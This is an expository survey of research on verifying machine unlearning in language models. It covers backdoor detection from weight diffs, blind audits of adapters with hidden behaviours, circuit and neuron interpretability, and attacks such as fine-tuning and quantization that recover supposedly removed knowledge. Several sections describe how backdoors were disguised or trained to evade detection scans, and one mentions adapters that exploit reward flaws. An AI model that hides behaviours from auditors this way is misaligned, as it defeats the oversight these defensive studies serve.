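Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own weight diffs. They made 4,760 small LoRA diffs, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. One model, for example, brought up basketball if the prompt began with the right digits. They then trained a single extra adapter on 4,660 of these diffs. With this adapter added, a fine-tuned model could answer "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100 diffs, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 without the adapter.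 The score was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, a type of trigger not used in the adapter's training.

Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise the news stories a model had learned, and each adapter was essentially useless on the other's task. Both tasks involved knowledge that fine-tuning had added. To build an adapter that reports whether knowledge is gone, researchers would need many labelled diffs, both from models that had lost the knowledge and from models that had only learned to hide it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described introspection adapters, a related technique that trains a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning.

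### Backdoors and the need for controls

To compare several methods on the same task, Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, to each have one of five backdoors. One of these models mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained a trigger, and in none otherwise. The researchers then ranked 72,558 words by how strongly each method pointed to them, without giving the methods the trigger or the training data. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word. The J++-lens is a less noisy version of the J-lens.

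| Version of the whale model | Weight diff, logit lens | Weight diff, J++-lens | Activations on ordinary text, logit lens | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words when there is no trigger | 17 | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Neurons reordered and rescaled | 2,032 | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Changes only to matrices that read from the stream | 3,007 | 261 | 4 | 1 |

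In 11 of 12 settings, the weight diff with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten. No method worked against every disguise. Training the model to keep its ordinary answers clean hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs, while reordering the neurons hid it from comparisons of weights. Reordering and rescaling make every weight appear to have changed, but matching the neurons to those in the original model should undo this, since fine-tuning changes each neuron only slightly.

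For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Comparison with the controls showed that two apparent successes were misleading. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the relevant words were those used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". When the researchers trained this backdoor with LoRA, the diff pointed to these words, but so did the control's. In other tests, the weights that read from the stream pointed to the trigger in both the backdoored model and the control, because both had learned to read it.

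An unlearning audit has the same problem. If an auditor finds that a diff is about virology, the developer may have removed virology knowledge, added more of it, or trained the model to refuse questions about it. As a control, the developer could fine-tune a copy of the original model on the texts used for unlearning, without trying to remove anything. If the two models' diffs differed, the auditor would know that the developer had done something more than fine-tune the unlearned model on those texts, but the knowledge could still be there.

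Khilar's method includes its own controls. In the worked example, a model answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever answer the user suggests. To find such a phrase, Khilar runs only the trusted base model and records the vector that each token in the vocabulary produces at the input of several early layers. Khilar then multiplies each vector by the weight diff. The length of the result is a score for how much the fine-tune changed the model's response to that token.

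These raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares several clean fine-tunes with each other and standardises each token's score:

z = (score − average clean score) / (standard deviation of clean scores).

Suppose "the" has a score of 8, and its average across clean fine-tunes is 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose "ledger" has a score of 5, and its clean average is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the higher raw score, but its standardised score (z) is 0.5, while that of "ledger" is 6. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised scores identified the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

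Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to new backdoors. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models with fewer than 500 million weights, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. However, the baseline has to match how the suspect model was trained. A simpler test for whether any backdoor was present wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the diffs to a common size corrected this.

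In Khilar's experiments, the trace in the weights was not a reliable sign of whether a backdoor still worked. In one experiment, restoring every scanned weight to its original value removed the trace, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. An attacker who knew the scoring formula could also train a model to evade it. When Khilar tried this on two backdoors, the trigger was no longer the top candidate, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

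### A blind audit of 68 adapters

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests more varied hidden behaviours. It compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and reports that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The figures here come from a Chinese news report on the work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

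The researchers collected 68 LoRA adapters, 63 of them from public sources. Of these, 58 gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as believing a false fact, exploiting flaws in a reward system, or giving hints about a secret word while refusing to say it. The other ten were clean controls. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Opus 5.5, received a folder for each adapter but no information about how the adapter was trained. It audited each of the 58 adapters three times with each of three sets of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

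With only the model's outputs, the auditor was right 40% of the time. Adding the main directions of change in the weights raised this to 61%, and adding neuron readouts raised it to 75%. One adapter made a model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. No prompt in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readouts identified it all three times.

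This is good evidence that weights contain information that outputs don't reveal. But 75% is a poor success rate for a certificate, since the best-equipped auditor still failed in about 44 of 174 audits. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which can be measured only on the clean controls, and ten controls are too few to measure them well. Even if the auditor had cleared all ten, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The same AI model also judged the answers against descriptions of each adapter's training, so the auditor and the judge could make the same mistakes.

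The accuracy may also depend on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviours. All 68 were LoRA adapters, whose low rank makes the main directions of change easier to isolate. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their harmful-compliance backdoor with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. When they compared activations, the best refusal word ranked 1,540th after full fine-tuning and 6,568th after LoRA. An adapter that Goel and colleagues trained on rank-one diffs described full fine-tunes well on one model and noticeably worse on another. The share of training devoted to the hidden behaviour probably matters too. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, and they warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune the top singular vectors would mostly describe the legitimate part. A developer who removes a model's virology knowledge and improves its coding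 in the same update would create that situation without intending to deceive.

The audit also covered only what a model had learned from fine-tuning. An auditor confirming a removal already knows what the developer intended to change and has to find out what is left. When Shone and Dunlap used their neuron comparison to do this on models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

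### Checking activations on the forgotten data

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing removal. Its verifier compares the internal activations of the original and unlearned models rather than inspecting their weights directly. It runs both models on the images that the provider was supposed to remove and on a matched set of retained images.

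For each image, the verifier measures four things:

- how much the set of strongly active units changed
- how far the activation vector turned
- how many of the image's nearest neighbours, among a set of reference images, are different
- how much less closely the image now resembles others of its kind

It averages each of four measures over the forgotten images and subtracts the average for the retained ones, so a change that affects all images equally cancels out. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times and recalculates the gaps to find out how large they could be by chance. It divides each original gap by its chance variation and accepts the provider's claim if the second-largest result exceeds what shuffling usually gives, so one unusual measure is not enough.

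Zhou and colleagues tested the verifier on three sets of images, using full retraining and five other unlearning methods. Its accuracy was 98.9% for requests to forget a whole category and 94.9% for requests to forget individual images. They also tested forgeries, in which a provider makes the model's answers look as though unlearning took place but leaves its internal representations the same. Checks based only on outputs accepted about 97% of these forgeries, while the verifier rejected more than 99%.

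The researchers also fine-tuned models on the images they were supposed to forget, using the correct labels. This changed the activations on those images but preserved the knowledge. The verifier rejected 96.8% of these models when the request was to forget a category and 92.9% when it was to forget individual images, so it can distinguish removal from at least one other kind of change that affects the same data.

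However, the accuracy figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. For the unlearning methods, the verifier was counted as correct if it accepted a model on which the provider had carried out the procedure, whether or not someone could later restore the knowledge. None of the four measures involves further training. An unlearned classifier that relearns easily, as some of Siddiqui and colleagues' did, could therefore pass.

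The verifier can also accept a model when only part of the data has been removed. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained models from scratch, leaving out some of the images they were asked to remove. When they left out only three-quarters, the verifier still accepted 84% of the models for requests to remove a category of images and 65% for requests to remove individual images. That margin might be acceptable for a privacy request, but if the data contained dangerous knowledge, the remaining quarter could be enough for a model to work out the rest.

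## Searching a single set of weights for the knowledge itself

An auditor of a published model may have only the final weights, with no earlier version to compare them to. The auditor then has to search those weights for the dangerous knowledge itself. Such a search can find knowledge that questioning the model misses, but it's much harder to say what an unsuccessful search proves.

### Reading the weights as words

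Vocabulary projection applies the logit lens to the weights of one model instead of a diff. For each MLP neuron, it scores every token by how strongly the neuron's output vector points toward it. If a neuron's top tokens are "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "wand", its vector is probably related to Harry Potter. The auditor doesn't have to run the model or think of a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons and about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so projecting all the neurons produces some 59 billion scores, which a modern AI chip can compute in seconds.

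Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used vocabulary projection to find hundreds of concept vectors in two open models. Each concept vector is a single vector in the weights that encodes one concrete concept. Projection gives a list of related words, which doesn't prove that the model relies on the vector, so a causal check is also needed. When the researchers ablated concept vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less susceptible to attacks meant to extract it.

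Existing unlearning methods, by contrast, barely changed the concept vectors and mostly suppressed their activations while the model was running. This is possible because a neuron's contribution is its activation times its vector. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the activation on a question about the subject is 5, so the neuron adds (15, 20) to the stream. If unlearning lowers the activation to 0.1, the neuron adds only (0.3, 0.4), but the vector is still (3, 4). An unusual prompt or a little fine-tuning that raises the activation back to 5 would restore the full contribution.

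An intact concept vector is therefore good evidence that a removal was incomplete. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because vocabulary projection works best on vectors that point toward particular output tokens. If a later layer transforms a vector into something else, its top tokens may be meaningless. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which may reduce this problem, but an auditor would still have to account for the exceptions.

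### Facts that many neurons share

In 2022, Dai and others reported that they could trace a fact to between two and five MLP neurons. If that were generally true, an auditor could find those few neurons and confirm that they no longer work. But the same method picks out two neurons for the choice between "that" and "those", which is a matter of grammar. The method may be finding neurons that influence the output, whether or not they store the knowledge.

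Shone and Dunlap tested facts by switching neurons off, and found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is readable even though it has no single location.

An auditor who tests neurons one at a time can miss a fact that several neurons share. In an invented example, three neurons each add 2 to the score of the correct answer, for a total of 6, and the best wrong answer scores 3. Deleting any one neuron leaves the correct answer at 4, so the model still gets it right, and the auditor would conclude that none of the three matters. Deleting two lowers the correct answer's score to 2, and the model gets the question wrong. Someone could still restore the right answer by doubling the remaining neuron's output weights, which raises its contribution to 4.

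Ablating a concept vector has the same limitation. It can show that the model needed the vector to answer the test questions, but it can't rule out that other vectors carry part of the same knowledge, because a part too weak to produce the answer alone won't show up in the test. To exclude other locations, the auditor would have to test combinations of neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹¹ pairs of MLP neurons and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ triples.

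### Locating a fact and editing it

Another way to locate a fact is causal tracing, which Meng and others used when they developed ROME. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records the activations. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which usually makes the correct answer much less likely. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores the original activations in one part of the model, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If the probability of "Paris" is 80% in the clean run, 10% in the noisy run and 50% after restoring a group of middle layers, those layers have an effect of 40 percentage points.

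Hase and others (2023) found that tracing a fact to particular layers of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit when replacing that fact with another. They edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing results. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to the success of the edits, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

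Tracing identifies where information about the subject passes through the model during a particular calculation, while an edit succeeds if it changes the output, and edits in many places can do that. Suppose layer 10 adds 5 to the score for "France", and an edit makes layer 20 add 8 to the score for "England". The model now outputs "England", but layer 10 still adds 5 for "France". A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the edited layer held the old fact or that the edit destroyed it.

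Tracing also has limited resolution. *But is it really in Rome*, an investigation of the method, points out that tracing restored ten layers at a time and did not identify a single layer containing all the factual knowledge, whereas ROME edits only one layer. Tracing results were also less decisive when the model was unsure of the next token. That matters for an unlearning audit because, after unlearning, a model is usually unsure or wrong about the facts the auditor wants to trace.

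### Many explanations for one network

A more ambitious auditor might try to work out how the model computes its answers and confirm that the explanation doesn't involve the dangerous knowledge. The explanation would usually consist of a circuit, which is a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and an account of what each part of the circuit does. Even when the weights are fixed and known, several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

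*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, with 18 connections in total. XOR can be built from simpler logic in many ways, such as "A or B, and not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers counted 56 such formulas up to three operations deep.

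They first listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one alone, with everything else removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. An interpretation counted if the neurons' activations always matched the gates' values. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

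They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using a stricter, causal test to search for neurons that could implement their steps. For example, the algorithm "A or B, and not both" gives 1 for the input (1, 0). If some neurons represent "A or B", then replacing their activations with those from the input (0, 0) should change the answer to 0. A match is perfect if every such swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this test couldn't establish which algorithm the network used or where.

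As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low, because the search left out larger circuits and gates that several neurons implement together. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity either.

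In another experiment, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more than computing XOR, so it may have fewer spare ways to do each task. Méloux and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to large language models. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest networks.

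Having several explanations is harmless if the auditor only needs one that predicts the model's answers, but it's a serious problem if a developer shows that one circuit no longer works and concludes that the capability is gone. In the XOR network, each of the 85 circuits could compute XOR on its own. The circuits overlap heavily because the network has only 18 connections, so breaking one would break many others, but the auditor would need to check the rest before concluding that all had failed.

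### Circuit evidence in a regulatory filing

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation covering the system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who used circuit discovery to describe that logic would file the same statement. The study used GPT-2 small and a standard task in circuit research, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

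Circuit discovery requires the analyst to choose, among other things, what to put in place of the removed components, how to score the result, and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took every option from a published implementation, combined them into a grid of 18,480 combinations, and fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations, and 8,279 of these produced no circuit that met the preset threshold. Software turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

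Two of these analyses picked at random have different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses have the same conclusion. Even the loosest threshold considered, 80%, is far above 41.1%.

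Standardising one choice at a time helped less than a regulator might hope.

| What all the analyses had in common | Pairs whose statements differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The way of removing components | 70.1% |
| The evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last row shows that much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. But analysts with circuits of equal size would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about something as basic as which third of the model was responsible.

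The circuits appear to be distinct mechanisms rather than different views of the same one. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections. Two circuits agreed on whether an example came out right or wrong 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy.

Among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen circuits, so the circuits weren't meaningless. Mahale notes that the study is limited to one small model and one task, and that a planned repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, had not been run at publication. Mahale also notes that the threshold rule discarded analyses unevenly, so one of the four evaluation metrics accounts for 52% of the usable results instead of the intended 25%.

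An unlearning audit would be harder than this test. GPT-2 small plainly has the behaviour the analysts were trying to explain, and circuit discovery measures which components contribute to it. If an unlearned model no longer gives the forbidden answer, the method has no correct answer to trace, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### How readable neurons are

In 2026, several groups argued that many interpretability researchers had been too pessimistic about individual neurons. For several years, these researchers had studied the features of sparse autoencoders instead, because each neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, so an analyst can trace circuits through the neurons directly.

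The most detailed case is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks (the experts) for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main function. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron the researchers studied. Given only a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

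Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the same company, estimating that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and calls the new figures rough estimates that depend on what counts as one job.

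There is some disagreement about how general these results are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if the loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A person reading a circuit has to deal with all of those neurons, so the falling share doesn't make the task easier.

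How easily a person can understand an explanation is also separate from how much of the network it covers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons covered less of the network and were harder to understand than explanations based on the main directions of variation in the activations. AlexNet is a weak guide to current language models, though. According to Cammarata, design improvements alone raised the share of readable neurons in the last layer of another old image model from almost none to at least 99%.

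### From readable neurons to missing knowledge

If the optimists are right, an auditor could have AI agents label every neuron in a model and then go through the list, which looked unrealistic a few years ago. The auditor would no longer have to guess how the model might store virology. A finite inventory is a much better basis for claiming that knowledge is absent than a search for known mechanisms.

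However, the inventory would have to be extremely thorough. If the 2% to 4% that Cammarata couldn't yet explain held for Llama-3.1-8B, between 18,000 and 37,000 of its 917,504 neuron poles would be unexplained. At the earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, a 3,000-word recipe takes up about 72,000 weights, which would fit in six neurons of 12,288 weights each.

Average loss also isn't sensitive enough to rule out something that small. Tigges and colleagues treat a 2.9% rise in loss as modest. If a model's average loss is 2, that is a rise of 0.058. Suppose one token in a million is about a given subject, and the model's loss on those tokens rises by 10, which would be disastrous for that subject. The average would rise by only 0.00001. The 0.058 rise is nearly 6,000 times larger. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed may matter little for ordinary text and still matter for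 a rare subject.

Labels can also omit rare functions. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "Tornado". After unlearning, a suppressed neuron may hardly fire on the forbidden subject. A description based on the texts that activate the neuron would then leave out that subject, although vocabulary projection might still reveal it.

The way models spread facts across neurons may be an even bigger obstacle. If the neurons behind a fact represent related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found, then the neurons behind a dangerous procedure might represent temperature, filtration and a common solvent. Each would have an accurate and innocent label. The danger comes from how the model combines these concepts, which depends on the connections between neurons.

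Those connections are harder to interpret than the neurons. A virtual weight measures how strongly one component directly affects another. It is the dot product of the vector the first component writes to the residual stream and the vector the second reads from it. Because a model has many more components than its stream has dimensions, some of these weights will be large by accident. For example, a two-dimensional stream might hold three unrelated features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but every pair still has a dot product of about −0.5.

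Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call connections between a model's components interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components that are never active together on ordinary text can have a large virtual weight between them, so someone inspecting the weights could infer a function that doesn't exist. To study this problem in a model that processes real text, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections by how much they affect the output and whether they help.

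An auditor who scanned a large model for strong connections would find many false leads. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹¹ pairs of MLP neurons, and the largest dot product among that many random pairs would be around 0.1.

Discarding the false leads is risky too, because it could remove the evidence an auditor most needs. The natural test for interference is whether two features are ever active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, researchers had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and suggested that these were interference. But the connections behind a capability that appears only after a secret password would look the same, since ordinary text doesn't contain the password.

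An auditor could get around some of this by measuring how often the search fails. For instance, a colleague could use fine-tuning to hide 60 known facts in copies of a model, then run an unlearning method that only suppresses them. If the search found all 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that its miss rate for such facts was below about 5%. But facts recently added by fine-tuning may well be easier to find than facts the model learned over trillions of tokens.

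### A test that doesn't need a location

An auditor can test whether the model's activations respond to a subject as if the model knew it, rather than look for where a fact is stored. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) developed such a test in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, and it needs only the final model. The test pairs a question about a subject, such as Harry Potter, with a copy in which the identifying names are replaced. The model processes both versions without writing an answer, and the test subtracts one set of activations from the other. This cancels most of the effect of grammar and wording, leaving a vector for what the model associates with the subject.

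The researchers expected these vectors to point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and to scatter if it doesn't. They divided the questions into ten batches, averaged the vectors in each, scaled the averages to length one, and computed the mean squared distance between them. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.2 when the cosine is 0.9 and 2 when the vectors are perpendicular.

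In ten models from three families, the researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 TOFU questions about invented authors, whom no model could know. The TOFU vectors were more scattered in all ten models, by an average of 1.20 on this scale, which is a very large gap. Some of the gap may come from the questions themselves, since questions about one fictional world have more in common than questions about unrelated authors. A comparison using Star Wars gave similar results, but it has the same weakness.

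Distinguishing known subjects from unknown ones is easier than distinguishing removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. For the second task, the researchers applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge with four attacks. The link between scatter and recovery was moderate, and its direction depended on the attack:

- With attacks that put examples in the prompt, recovery was lower when the vectors were more scattered (a rank correlation of −0.51).
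- With activation steering, which adds a vector to the stream while the model runs, a related measure of scatter had the opposite relationship with recovery (+0.48).
- With GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that forces an answer, greater spread in the raw activations also went with more recovery (+0.45).
- With attempts to detect whether a text was in the training data, no measure was a reliable predictor.

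A correlation of 0.5 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. In many of the runs, unlearning had failed or had damaged the model. Among the 26 or 27 runs that met the researchers' standard for successful unlearning, only the result for examples in the prompt was both stable and statistically significant.

The test is more useful for rejecting a model than for clearing one. Gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten text to zero but left the vectors almost as tightly aligned as before, which is a good reason to suspect suppression. Scattered vectors are harder to interpret. RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector, could scatter the vectors without removing the knowledge. Peleg and colleagues didn't have a model that had never been taught the knowledge, so they couldn't establish how scattered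 the vectors would be if it were gone. If the correlations for steering and GCG hold up, a developer who scattered the vectors to pass the test might make the knowledge easier for some attackers to recover.

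## What models that passed unlearning tests still contained

An auditor can also attack a model that has passed an unlearning test and see whether the knowledge it was meant to unlearn comes back. If it does, the knowledge was still in the weights, unless the attack supplied it. Researchers have run experiments like this since 2023, and much of the disagreement about them is over whether the attack supplied the knowledge.

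### Edited facts

Patil and others (2023) used ROME and similar editing methods to delete individual facts from GPT-J and other models, then tried to recover them. One attack rephrased the question. Another applied the logit lens to the activations in the middle layers, where an answer can show up before later layers suppress it. The attacker could submit a short list of candidate answers, and the list included the deleted answer 38% of the time.

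That test is realistic if the attacker can check candidates easily. But guessing is also more likely to succeed with a list. If the deleted fact is a person's native language, a list of common languages will often include it, so part of the 38% may reflect answers anyone could have guessed.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning on the forbidden material is a stronger attack than rephrasing a question, but it can teach the model answers that its weights no longer contained. Developers could account for this by comparing how much training the model needs to relearn the material with how much a model that was never taught it needs, but they rarely have such a model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining the unlearned model on some of the deleted facts and testing it on others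 that nobody could infer from them.

They began with a definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removed the answer completely, the weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. With Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, this means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

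where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it directly for a large model, so the experiment looks for signs that it is above zero.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and the birth years of invented people. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions and made Llama-3-8B unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four parts, or 628 questions, and tested it on the fifth. Knowing one invented person's birth year doesn't help a model guess another's, so a model that had lost all of them should have stayed at chance on the last 157.

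The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. For the main results, the researchers used only models whose accuracy on other material had fallen by 5% or less. They divided each model's accuracy after retraining by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. This recovery rate was above 88% in every test. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that the researchers later updated some results without changing the conclusions.

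A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that has lost all of it still gets some answers right by guessing. In an example with invented numbers, the original model scores 65% on a four-option test and the retrained one scores 57.2%, which is 88% of 65%. A model that only guessed would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 38%. Counting only points above chance, the attack recovered 32.2 of 40, or about 80%, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

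Retraining on some facts can bring back others if unlearning suppressed them all in the same way, because undoing the suppression for some facts undoes it for the rest. Deeb and Roger checked that their attack could detect hidden knowledge by testing it on a model they knew contained some. They trained invented birthdays into one set of layers, then applied gradient ascent only to the other layers, so the weights that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. The attack recovered the birthdays from this model.

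Even when the unlearning method RMU was strengthened until the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep, retraining still brought back much of what it was supposed to forget. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, do poorly on RMU models even though attackers can still get the knowledge out with the right prompts. An auditor who relied on these probes could therefore clear a model that still had the knowledge.

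Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also restore supposedly unlearned capabilities. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and others (2024) recovered most of them by fine-tuning on ten such examples. Ten examples unrelated to biology can't teach a model hundreds of biology facts, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

### Rounding the weights

Zhiwei Zhang and others (2024) recovered knowledge without training the model. They used quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears.

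Rounding a model's weights often restores knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, because developers try to preserve the model's other abilities and so change its weights only slightly. Models unlearned this way retained an average of 21% of the forbidden knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

Rounding a model's weights uses no forbidden text and doesn't require the original weights, so an auditor who has only the final model can run this test with little compute. Rounding can only discard information from the weights it is applied to, so any knowledge the rounded model shows must have been in the unlearned weights.

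The texts in that experiment were real, so the model could have learned about them elsewhere in its training. A later post, *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, repeats the test on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. It also includes a control that most recovery experiments lack, a model trained only on the authors to be kept. Recovery can then be measured as the extra probability that a compressed model gives to the right answers compared with the control, which never saw the authors to be forgotten.

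### Twenty-three models that had unlearned cybersecurity

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published the most detailed study so far of how unlearned models retain knowledge they appear to have lost. They used public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn the 1,987-question cybersecurity part of WMDP. The figures again come from 新智元.

The usual test shows a model four options and records which letter it picks. On this test, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A second test removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still got the highest probability on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

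The right comparison would be a model that was never taught the material. It would probably score above 25% on these questions, because good wrong answers are hard to write and the right one may sound more plausible. That could account for some of the correct rankings. The other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form this test doesn't detect.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which unlearning had lowered the scores. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's calculation. This is the reverse of the password-locked model described earlier, because the trigger switches the capability off instead of on. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test produced models of this kind, whose low scores seem to come from the trigger.

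With the other group of methods, the model seems to compute the answer about halfway through its layers and then suppress it near the end. This group includes gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), and TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that it will resist real ones. These methods raised the activations of a group of neurons that are normally active on all text, by 3 to 50 times for most of the methods and by as much as several hundred times for TAR.

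An earlier study, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), found less evidence that a test's format can hide answers a model could still give. It applied rephrased prompts and other simple attacks to eight unlearning methods in three model families. Adding irrelevant Hindi text before a question raised accuracy to 57.3% for one method, ELM, but RMU and TAR held up well. Accuracy was roughly the same whether measured from the models' answers or from the probabilities behind them.

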